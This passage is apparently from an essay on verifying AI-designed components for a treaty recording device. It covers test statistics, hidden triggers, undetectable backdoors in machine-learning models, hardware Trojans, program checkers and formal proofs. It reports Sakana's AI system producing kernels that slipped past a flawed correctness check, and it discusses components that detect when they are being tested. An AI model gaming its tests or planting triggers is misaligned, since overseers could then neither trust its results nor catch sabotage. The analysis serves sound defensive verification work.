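After 10,000 tests without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the component fails on at most about 3 inputs in 10,000. A component that fails more often than that would pass all the tests less than one time in twenty. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

The rule also works for time. After *t* hours without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*t* per hour, and several copies of a component can share the hours. Making the component faster doesn't shorten the test, because a component that handles more inputs per hour also has more chances to fail in each hour of service.

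If the two states run 100 recording devices for a year under realistic traffic and none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03 per device per year. Across 200 sites, that still allows an average of up to six failures a year. To support a bound of 0.001, the states would need 3,000 device-years without a failure, which would take 15 years with 200 devices.

They may not need such a low figure for accidental faults. If a device loses an hour of records at a random moment every 30 years or so, no operator can plan a training run of several months around it. The exception is a fault that an operator can trigger, such as a memory that overflows under heavy traffic, so the tests should include traffic that a cheat might send as well as ordinary traffic.

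### One failure in a billion hours

For some components even rare accidents are unacceptable. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. By the 3/*t* rule, showing that a component meets the requirement would take three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years of testing with one copy or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

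Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) by calculating how long testers would wait for a single failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers would wait an average of more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

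Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after one bug was removed to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and the remaining bugs cause failures only rarely. In data on some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

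Components that rarely have to act are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and testers can run each test in a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. At one input a month, it falls to 16 days. They warned that few real-time systems are like this, but a plan's designers have some choice over which jobs to give opaque components. An emergency shutdown that acts a few times a year is much easier to test than the recording device, which might handle 30 million packets of data a second.

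Littlewood and Strigini asked whether other evidence could make up for short tests. They began with an observer who has no prior opinion about a program's failure rate and has watched it run for *t* hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is

*t* / (*t* + *s*).

The observer can therefore give even odds that the program will last as long again as it already has. Anyone who wants to conclude more from a short test needs strong reasons to trust the program beforehand. For example, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million hours must practically have believed, before the test, that the program would last that long.

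The designer's record might be one reason to trust a part nobody understands. If a design method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which is far too low for an aircraft. An AI designer could build up a longer record quickly, and after 1,000 successes the chance of failure would be about 1 in 1,000. But the formula assumes that the next design comes from the same population as the earlier ones. That would be a poor assumption about a hostile designer, who could do honest work on every project until one was worth sabotaging.

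Some complex products are extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large failure in January 1990. People learned how reliable the switches were by using many copies, though, and a high-leverage plan may not allow years of use before anyone depends on a component.

In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their argument but denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit. Cheap computers had made it feasible to simulate very long periods of operation. They thought the main doubts would then be whether the test equipment worked properly and whether testers could reliably tell if each output was correct. The second doubt is small for the recording device, because its correct output can be calculated.

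The difficulty is greater if the component is itself an AI system. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the acceptable failure rate for safety-critical tasks at about one failure in 100 million hours and thinks today's AI components cannot achieve it. An AI-designed circuit need not have this weakness, because it can be an ordinary digital device that does the same thing every time.

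### Hidden triggers

A cheating operator doesn't choose inputs at random, so the 3/*n* rule says little about deliberate faults. Suppose the designer made the device stop recording when it receives one particular 64-bit number. There are 2⁶⁴ such numbers, or about 18 billion billion. If testers try *n* of them at random, their chance of finding the trigger is

1 − (1 − 2⁻⁶⁴)^*n* ≈ *n* / 2⁶⁴,

where the approximation holds as long as *n* is much smaller than 2⁶⁴. A trillion tests find the trigger with a probability of about 5 in 100 million. After those tests, the 3/*n* rule puts the device's failure rate on random inputs at no more than 3 in a trillion. That is correct, and an operator who knows the number can still switch off the recording whenever it suits.

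Each bit added to the trigger doubles the testers' work and takes the designer almost no extra effort. A longer trigger is also less likely to be set off by accident. If the device compares every position in a stream of 400 gigabits a second with its trigger, random data will set off a 64-bit trigger about once every year and a half, and somebody might notice. With a 128-bit trigger, the average wait is more than a billion billion years.

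The trigger could be something outside the data, such as the number of packets, the time on the device's clock, or a certain pattern of delays. Testers can set the clock forward, but they can't try every pattern of delays.

A trigger is useful only to someone who knows it and can deliver it. An operator might learn it from whoever controls the AI designer, or an AI system running in the data centre might send it without the operator's knowledge. The states could reduce this risk by keeping the designer away from anyone who will later have access to the sites, but they would have to do this for as long as the devices are in use.

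### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

A backdoor can be more flexible than a single secret number. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the amount. The bank wants to know whether the model contains such a backdoor.

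The most general result in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" applies to a bank that hires a company to train a model for judging loan applications, and that can only give the model inputs and look at its outputs. The company adds a check for digital signatures to the model. A digital signature is a code attached to a message. Anyone can verify it, but only the holder of a secret key can produce it. The altered model treats one part of every application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the company wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered model differs from the original.

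This construction works for any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and nearly all modern cryptography depends on their existence. Blocking each trigger once it's discovered doesn't help much, because the company can always produce a new one and nobody else can work out how.

A digital circuit can check signatures, just as a neural network can, so a designer could build the same backdoor into the recording device. Engineers who could read the design would probably notice a signature checker that didn't belong there. If the design is opaque, the checker might be one unexplained structure among millions, and the engineers would be in much the same position as the bank.

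Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also proved, under certain assumptions, that a company can tamper with two simple types of model so that no efficient procedure can distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one. This holds even for a bank that can see the whole model and all its training data. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. For random Fourier features, a method that feeds the data through randomly chosen waves, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices are hard, as much recent cryptography does. For networks with one hidden layer of a standard kind, the proof assumes that a particular faint pattern in random data is hard to find.

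These proofs don't cover the large models in use today. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to a class of deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix and whose other layers satisfy a smoothness condition. The backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same. The tampered and honest networks are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would hardly help anyone tell them apart. The paper also reports a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions, where people without the key could do more to mislead the model than the person who had it.

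Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reports a more encouraging result for a weaker attacker, one who can insert a backdoor only through falsely labelled training data. If a training process can learn a secret trigger rule from examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same process and recover the rule. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, attacker and defender both succeeded when the rule was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

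The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which a copy of the model doesn't supply. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly or choose the random numbers. An AI system that designs a circuit has that kind of control over the whole circuit, so the earlier, more pessimistic results are the better guide to the recording device.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

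*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how someone might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, and compares this to washing your hands without first checking them for germs. The method runs the suspect component on random inputs and uses the outputs to work out the answer for the input that matters, which the component never receives.

The simplest case is a linear function *f*, which here means that *f*(*a* + *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*), with numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. To find *f*(*x*), the user picks a random number *u*, runs the component on *u* and *x* − *u*, and adds the two outputs. Each of the two inputs is equally likely to be any possible number, whatever *x* is. If the component is wrong on one random input in a thousand, the sum is wrong at most two times in a thousand, even if *x* is the trigger. Repeating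 this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes errors rarer still.

Random tests can show that a component works on nearly all inputs, though not that it works on every one. That is enough here because the method turns good average behaviour into reliable behaviour on each input, including inputs chosen by an adversary.

The method depends on the correct answers having a known structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove versions for data whose true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain simple logical rules such as shallow decision trees. For linear functions of many variables on a bounded region, subtracting can give a point outside the region, so their procedure picks two random points on a line through *x* and extrapolates from the component's replies. In the basic version, small errors in those replies grow in proportion to the number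 of variables. Nobody has shown that the answers people want from a general AI system have a simple enough structure for this method.

The two states could choose a linear fingerprint function for their device. But anyone who knows such a function can easily construct false data with the same fingerprint as the real data, so the states would have to keep part of the function secret from the operators.

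The states might do better to put a well-understood unit in front of the device to encrypt all traffic with a key that the operator learns only afterwards. The device would then fingerprint the encrypted traffic. The operator could no longer send the device a chosen number, because the cipher would change it unpredictably. At an audit, the states would reveal the key and recompute the fingerprints. The unit would have to keep up with the traffic, and the states would have to trust it too. It also wouldn't stop a trigger made of packet sizes or delays.

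### Two designs from one agency

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes, helped shape two public standards that contained unexplained choices. Those choices strengthened one standard and made a backdoor possible in the other.

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the 1970s with advice from the NSA, and the US government adopted it in 1977. DES scrambles data using eight tables, each of which replaces six bits with four. The tables were public, but IBM and the NSA kept the reasons for their design secret. In 1976 Martin Hellman, Whitfield Diffie and other researchers at Stanford found patterns in the tables that random tables would not have had, and warned of a possible trapdoor.

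In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack ciphers by following how small changes in the input spread through the cipher. DES resisted this attack surprisingly well, but small changes to its tables could make it much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of DES's designers at IBM, confirmed that the team had known about the attack in 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. They had kept this secret because the NSA thought that publishing it would help others break ciphers.

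The other standard was Dual EC, a random number generator that came largely from the NSA. NIST, the US standards agency, published it in 2006. It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. Points on such a curve can be added together, and so multiplied by whole numbers. In simplified form, the generator takes a secret number *s*, publishes most of *sQ* as its output, and uses *sP* to make its next secret number. Suppose someone knows a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*. Then

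*e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*,

so that person can turn an output into the next secret and predict everything that follows. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities. Calculating *e* from *P* and *Q* is infeasible. Whoever creates the two points, however, can choose *e* first.

In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed publicly that Dual EC, a random number generator standardised by NIST, could contain a backdoor, but they could not show that anyone held the key. In 2013, news reports about documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had planted the weakness on purpose, and NIST withdrew Dual EC the next year. In 2015, Juniper Networks discovered unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers found that someone had replaced *Q*, one of the elliptic curve points Dual EC uses, with a different point, which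 probably made a backdoor built for one party useful to another.

Outside testers could not have distinguished the two cases by running the designs. DES would have encrypted and decrypted correctly whether or not its design was hostile. Researchers noticed a slight statistical bias in Dual EC's output in 2006, but the bias would have been the same if nobody had known *e*. Testers were right to be suspicious of both designs, because each contained an expert's unexplained choice that might have been hostile, though only the one in Dual EC was.

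Cryptographers learned more from mathematics and from the specifications. Diffie and Hellman calculated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try every 56-bit DES key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in less than three days. Shumow and Ferguson's argument likewise needed only the published formulas, and it showed that users can keep anyone from knowing *e* by generating *Q* with a public random procedure.

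The same remedy would have damaged DES, because random tables would have been much weaker against differential cryptanalysis. The states could likewise take decisions about the recording device away from its designer by fixing constants and drawing random numbers themselves, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest for the random numbers in training. But if they took away too many, they would lose the expertise that made the designer worth using.

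### Altered chips

A chip can contain a malicious change, which engineers call a hardware Trojan, even if its original design did not. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk mainly in the early stages of design and manufacture, before a buyer has anything to test.

*Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), an extended version of work first presented in 2013, showed how little such a change might involve. Manufacturers add small amounts of other materials, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Becker and colleagues changed the dopants in some existing transistors and added no circuits. The wiring still looks correct in every layer, so the change resists detailed optical inspection and comparison with a chip known to be good, according to a passage from the work in Threatpost's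 *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*. The researchers applied the method to a random number generator design used in Intel processors. The altered generator was much easier to predict but still passed its built-in self-test and standard statistical tests of randomness.

In 2014 another group of researchers showed that such changes are visible under suitable electron or ion microscopes. This inspection destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. Suppose the two states order 400 devices, destroy 200 at random and install the rest. The inspectors have a 99.9% chance of examining at least one altered device if the manufacturer altered ten, but only a 50% chance if it altered one. One altered device may be enough to hide a training run.

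The inspectors also need something to compare the chips with. A perfect match with the approved design shows that the factory followed it, but provides no evidence about whether an AI designer put a trigger in it.

In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a review from Oxford, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) evaluated countermeasures from design to manufacture and concluded that no single technique gives enough protection. They recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest checks for chips whose sabotage would do the most harm. They also recommend verification by neutral third parties where companies will not open their factories to customers. The recording device would need the strictest checks. The states would need only a few hundred devices, so they could afford checks that would be far too expensive for millions of ordinary chips.

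### Designs that game their tests

A designer that revises its designs to raise their test scores can also defeat a test without any hostile intention. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write and repeatedly improve kernels, the low-level programs that run on Nvidia's chips. Sakana reported that many kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard code. Users soon found problems, and one user showed that a kernel listed as about 150 times faster was actually about three times slower.

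Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in how the test program handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. In at least one case, the kernel seems to have read the right answer from memory where the reference program had left it. Sakana then strengthened the test and revised its claims. People found the mistake within days because the kernels were public and anyone with the right chip could time them, whereas a secret device in a treaty would get much less scrutiny.

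Flaws in a test matter more as the search becomes more powerful. Suppose one candidate design in a million does the job, and one in 10,000 doesn't do the job but passes by exploiting a flaw in the test. A designer who tries millions of candidates and keeps those that pass will end up with about 100 false successes for every real one.

The number of attempts is less of a problem if the test is sound. Suppose a designer tries *N* candidates, each on *n* new random inputs, and submits the first to pass them all. By the union bound, the chance that any candidate with a failure rate of at least *p* passes is at most *N*(1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about (3 + ln *N*)/*n*, compared with 3/*n* for a single candidate. For a million candidates the bound is about 17/*n*, so testers can bring it back to 3/*n* by running about six times as many tests. More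 tests would not have made up for the flaw in Sakana's check.

Testers can protect themselves by keeping the final tests secret until the design is fixed, and by running the reference calculation on a separate machine. They also have to make sure that the component can't detect when it is being tested. For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned on their full pollution controls in response. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. The two states could check their devices at unannounced times during normal service. This would catch a device that works properly only in the laboratory, but not one that works properly everywhere until it receives a signal that only a cheat would send.

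## What proofs and answer-by-answer checks can show

A hidden trigger is of little use to a hostile designer if people check every output before acting on it. The trigger has to produce a wrong output, and the check catches that output even if nobody anticipated the trigger. The simplest check of this kind is multiplying two claimed factors to see whether they give the original number. Computer scientists have found others for tasks where right and wrong answers look similar.

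### Checking a matrix product

Suppose an opaque component receives two square tables of numbers, the matrices *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns. It returns a third matrix *C*, which should be the product *AB*. Recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper test:

1. After the component has delivered *C*, flip a coin *n* times to get a vector *r* of zeros and ones.
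2. Compute *Br*, and multiply the result by *A* to get *A*(*Br*).
3. Compute *Cr*.
4. Accept *C* if the two results are equal, and reject it otherwise.

The test multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes about 3*n*² multiplications. For *n* = 10,000 that is 300 million, compared with a trillion for recomputing the product.

A correct *C* always passes. If *C* is wrong, the matrix *D* = *AB* − *C* has a nonzero entry *d* in some column *j*. The corresponding entry of *Dr* is *d* × *r*ⱼ plus terms that don't involve *r*ⱼ. Whatever the other coin flips were, this sum is different for *r*ⱼ = 0 and *r*ⱼ = 1, so it is zero for at most one of them. *C* fails whenever the sum isn't zero, so a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/2.

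For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the component returns 51 in place of 50. With *r* = (0, 1), *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50) and *Cr* is (22, 51), so the check finds the error. With *r* = (1, 0), both results are (19, 43) and the check misses it. Twenty rounds with new coin flips reduce the chance of missing the error to at most 2⁻²⁰, less than one in a million, and take 0.6% of the arithmetic needed to recompute a product of the larger size.

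The bound holds for every wrong *C*, including one that a hostile designer chose, as long as the designer could not predict *r*. A designer who knew that *r* would be (1, 0) could hide any error in the second column. The trusted base therefore contains the random number source and the computer that runs the test, but not the component.

Most of the arithmetic in training an AI model is matrix multiplication, so inspectors could use the test to check an operator's declared jobs instead of rerunning them in full. But AI chips round their results, so inspectors would have to accept small differences, which a dishonest operator could exploit to some extent.

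### Program checkers and certificates

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this idea into a general definition in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). A program checker receives a program *P*, an input *x* and a number *k*, and may also run *P* on other inputs. It must meet two conditions:

- If *P* is correct on every input, the checker accepts *P*(*x*) with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.
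- If *P*(*x*) is wrong, the checker rejects it with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

If *P*(*x*) is right but *P* makes mistakes on other inputs, the checker may either accept the answer or report a bug. The definition therefore doesn't require anyone to find out whether *P* is reliable in general, which is the part of testing that takes so much work.

One of Blum and Kannan's checkers tests an answer that comes with no obvious evidence. Suppose a program *P* compares two network diagrams, *G* and *H*, and reports that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker picks one of the diagrams at random, shuffles its labels and runs *P* on *G* and the shuffled copy. If *P* is correct, it will return yes for a copy of *G* and no for a copy of *H*. But if *G* and *H* do match, a shuffled copy of one is indistinguishable from a shuffled copy of the other. *P* then has only an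 even chance of giving the expected answer in each test, so repeating the test will soon reveal the mistake.

A designer can also build a component around a certifying algorithm, which returns each answer with a certificate that makes the answer easy to check. A component might report that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21, with the certificate 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071. Anyone can confirm that 21 divides both numbers. The equation shows that any number that divides both must also divide 21, so no common divisor is larger. A certificate is useful only if checking it is easier than solving the problem again.

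Such checks exist for sorting, solving equations, many scheduling and routing problems, and some problems of finding the cheapest plan under fixed constraints. These jobs all have a precise definition of a right answer. To use a check, people also need to have the input, be able to wait for the result, and be able to do without the answer if it fails. A forecast of how a rival government will respond to an inspection can't be checked this way, because nobody can define the right answer in a form that a program could check beforehand.

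Answer-by-answer checking doesn't suit the recording device well either, because a checker for every fingerprint would have to do most of the recorder's work. Checking outputs also doesn't detect side effects, such as information leaked through timing.

### Proof checkers

If people have to rely on a component while it runs, they can ask for a certificate for its design, such as a formal proof. The designer writes the specification, the design and the proof in a language precise enough for a proof checker to test whether each step follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. In Lean, a widely used language of this kind, the checker is called the kernel.

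For the recording device, the theorem might be that after any sequence of packets, the device's memory holds the correct fingerprint of every packet. There are far too many sequences to test, but a proof can cover them all. The designer supplies an invariant, a condition on the device's internal state that implies the theorem. The proof then shows that the invariant holds when the device is switched on, and that each tick of the device's clock preserves it, whatever arrives on the cables.

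If the design contained a trigger that stopped the recording, the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. This holds whether the trigger has eight bits or 128, so the designer gains nothing by making it longer. The designer must produce a proof or see the design rejected. Such a proof is the strongest answer available to the argument that opaque parts only move the trust elsewhere, because the two states would not need to trust the designer about anything the theorem covers.

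Users must still trust the kernel, which could contain a bug, and the axioms. Lean lets an author declare a new axiom, and a false one can be used to prove anything. Users therefore have Lean list the axioms each theorem depends on. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) allowed only Lean's three standard axioms in a project where AI agents wrote all the proofs.

Until recently, experts took years to write such proofs. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days under one researcher. Mathematicians had accepted a human proof of the theorem since the 1990s. The local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, had no proof until OpenAI's models found one on 18 October 2026, and a Lean version followed the next day. The local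 smoothing proof is closer to what the proposal needs, because Lean's kernel could confirm the result before mathematicians had time to study the argument.

Hickey's project shows what kinds of error remain. Over 37 days in July and August 2026, a small group of AI agents built a library of more than 320,000 lines of Lean, and no human reviewed any of the proofs. Hickey reports that no incorrect proof entered the record. Yet the project's log of caught errors is numbered up to 256, and it includes claims with too wide a scope, explanations that named the wrong mechanism, and formal statements that did not mean what they appeared to mean. A kernel can't catch the last kind, because a proof of the wrong statement is still a valid proof. Whether people can judge a specification well enough to notice such an error is a separate problem.

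### What engineers have verified in AI-made designs

A few engineering projects have checked AI designs in ways similar to machine-checked mathematics, though these designs, unlike mathematics, have to work in the physical world.

In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, an AI system that repeatedly rewrites programs to improve them. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the design of Google's AI chips, and the chip's designers confirmed that the new circuit still computed the same results. The specification was easy to get right because people already trusted the old circuit and only had to require that the new one behave the same way. The gain was small, because Google's ordinary design software would have found the same simplification at a later stage.

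Hickey attempted something much broader. In five weeks, working mainly in the evenings and at weekends, he directed AI agents that produced a compiler, a small operating program and a processor, and he submitted the processor's design to a shared manufacturing run. Different tools checked different stages:

| Stage | How it was checked |
|---|---|
| From the specification to the generated design files | Proofs in Lean |
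| From those files to the circuit description that the chip software reads | Automatic equivalence check |
| From the circuit description to the network of logic gates | Automatic equivalence check |

An equivalence check feeds the same inputs to two circuits and adds logic that outputs 1 whenever their results differ. A solver then searches for an input that produces a 1. If it proves there is none, the circuits match. Hickey used this method for the later stages because no public tool could translate general circuit descriptions into Lean. The user has to trust the solver, though Tan (2026) points out in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that such solvers can produce certificates that an independent program can check.

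The proofs covered only part of the processor. In the version Hickey measured, 288 of the 902 one-bit memory cells came from files that Lean had checked. AI agents wrote the circuits for the other 614 directly. For those circuits, an equivalence check can show only that later stages preserved the agents' design, not that the design was correct. Nobody has tested the chip itself, which the manufacturer expects to deliver in May 2027. Hickey is a specialist in formal proof with decades of experience, so his pace is weak evidence about what two governments' engineers could manage. It does suggest that the effort of proving a critical component will no longer be the main reason to leave it unproved.

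Tan's approach is to decide separately, for each piece of an engineering job, whether an AI may do it and what has to happen before anyone uses the result. He tried this on the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing, dividing the analysis into 17 units of work. An AI system wrote the program that generates the spar's shape, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. Established software did the calculations.

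The stress calculations gave the most instructive result. Their values were within the limits, but this kind of calculation divides the spar into small pieces, and engineers trust it only if the answer converges as the pieces get smaller. The evidence of convergence did not meet the standard Tan had set in advance, so the workflow did not count the values as a pass and referred the question to an engineer. Tan does not claim that the spar is safe.

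### Bugs in verified systems

Software that people verified before the recent AI systems has been in use long enough to show where failures occur, and the evidence on the proved parts is encouraging.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers and checked whether the results differed. Over three years they reported more than 325 new bugs to compiler developers. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose main stages have a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the original does. Yang and colleagues found errors in an early, unproved stage of CompCert, which its developers fixed. They then spent about six years of processor time testing the newer version and found no program that it compiled incorrectly, a better result than for any other compiler they tested.

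They also found a fault that the proof could not have excluded. CompCert sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits that the real processor allows. The proof used a mathematical model of the processor that did not include this limit. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instruction, so the fault did no harm.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, reports 16 bugs in three verified systems, in which several computers keep shared data consistent even when some of them fail. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. None was a mistake in the protocols that the proofs covered.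 In one system, for example, a crash at the wrong moment could destroy saved data because the code that wrote to the disk did not behave as the proof assumed.

These bugs are violated assumptions of the kind that contracts are meant to make explicit, and most were easy to find once people knew where to look. A testing tool that Fonseca and colleagues built to focus on the boundaries of the verified part could detect 13 of the 16. Testing the recorder's ports, memory chips and power supply would therefore still be worthwhile after someone had proved its logic correct.

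### A proof that omitted the property that failed

Wi-Fi networks show how a correct proof can miss the property that matters. When a phone joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers published a proof in 2005 that this exchange keeps the key secret and confirms each side's identity. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that lets someone nearby read traffic without ever learning the key. It works as follows:

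1. The phone receives the third message, installs the key and sets its packet counter to the starting value.
2. The attacker blocks the phone's fourth message, which would have confirmed that the third arrived.
3. The access point assumes that the third message was lost and sends it again.
4. The phone installs the same key a second time and resets the counter.

The phone encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of bits computed from the key and the counter. After the reset it uses the same streams again. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are two packets encrypted with the same stream *s*, and ⊕ means adding bit by bit without carrying, then

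(*m*₁ ⊕ *s*) ⊕ (*m*₂ ⊕ *s*) = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂.

The stream cancels out, so an attacker who can guess the contents of one packet can read the other.

The proof was right that the key would stay secret, but it did not model when the phone installs the key, so it could not show that this happens only once. For over a decade, nobody seems to have noticed that this gap mattered. Vanhoef began to suspect a problem when he read the code that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice.

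Manufacturers fixed the flaw with a software update. The recording device could have a similar flaw. If a power cut restarted its fingerprint numbering, an operator might be able to overwrite old records by unplugging it. A proof that every fingerprint is correct when the device stores it would still be valid.

### What a proof of security assumes

Proofs about cryptographic protocols have a further limit. They usually give a method, called a reduction, for turning an attack that breaks the protocol into a way to solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. Such a proof shows that the protocol is secure if the problem is hard, but it doesn't show that the problem is hard.

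Nobody has proved that nearly all the cryptography in use is secure. Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022) explains that anyone can check a proposed decryption by encrypting it again and comparing the result with the original ciphertext, so decryption belongs to NP. If every problem in NP had a fast solution, secure encryption of this kind would be impossible, and nobody has ruled that out. Cryptographers rely on the fact that capable people have tried for decades to solve certain problems quickly and failed.

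In October 2026 this kind of evidence failed for two well-known hypotheses, neither of which supports commonly used cryptography. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and the hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent 2. The other hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

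For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM reduces the step count by less than 2%, and the method has enormous fixed overhead. But the hypotheses ruled out any improvement in the exponent, and computer scientists had used them to argue that many other problems were hard. According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, many experts had come to regard a related problem about triangles in networks as one of the most reliably hard in the field. The two had tried a similar approach with other formulas, without success.

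How the result was found matters for opaque components. An Anthropic employee had asked an unreleased Claude model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. In one session without human input, the model instead found an algorithm that undermined the assumption behind them. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended the algorithm, and Claude later checked the main results in Lean.

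*Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) points out that the older reductions remain correct but no longer give evidence that anything is hard. Similarly, if someone had written a security proof in Lean based on a hypothesis that was later refuted, Lean's kernel would still accept the proof today, but it would no longer give evidence of security.

### Which cryptography depends on the refuted hypotheses

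The constructions Claude was examining belong to fine-grained cryptography. *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (Couteau, Melissaris and Sajith, 2026) describes this as cryptography that only has to resist attackers with moderately more computing time than the honest users. If the users spend *N* steps, an attacker might need *N*². The constructions relied on the difficulty of finding *k* connected points in a random network where the weights of the connections between them add up to zero. The new algorithm solves this problem faster than the constructions' hardness assumption allowed, so their stated basis no longer holds.

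Some fine-grained cryptography needs only an idealised scrambling function, such as Ralph Merkle's scheme from the 1970s, in which two parties agree on a key. Couteau and colleagues look for assumptions whose failure would at least be useful, such as the difficulty of solving large systems of linear equations. If that assumption proved false, engineers would gain a faster way to solve them.

Widely used cryptography relies on other problems. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, elliptic-curve systems on a problem about points on curves, and several newer standards on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The 3SUM hypothesis could not have supported any of them, because researchers already knew how to solve 3SUM in *n*² steps. Two states need far more protection than that. If an honest user performs *N* = one billion steps, *N*²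 is a billion billion steps, which a large AI data centre can perform in about a second.

More refutations followed within weeks. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had suggested that refuting hypotheses about satisfiability, the problem of making a logical formula true, might require other techniques. Later in October, OpenAI and Anthropic each found an algorithm that refuted the best known of these, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) showed that many conclusions drawn from it still hold, almost unchanged, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which is itself unproved. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that current techniques are far from proving hardness for general computers without any such assumption.

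### Assumptions inside a sealed device

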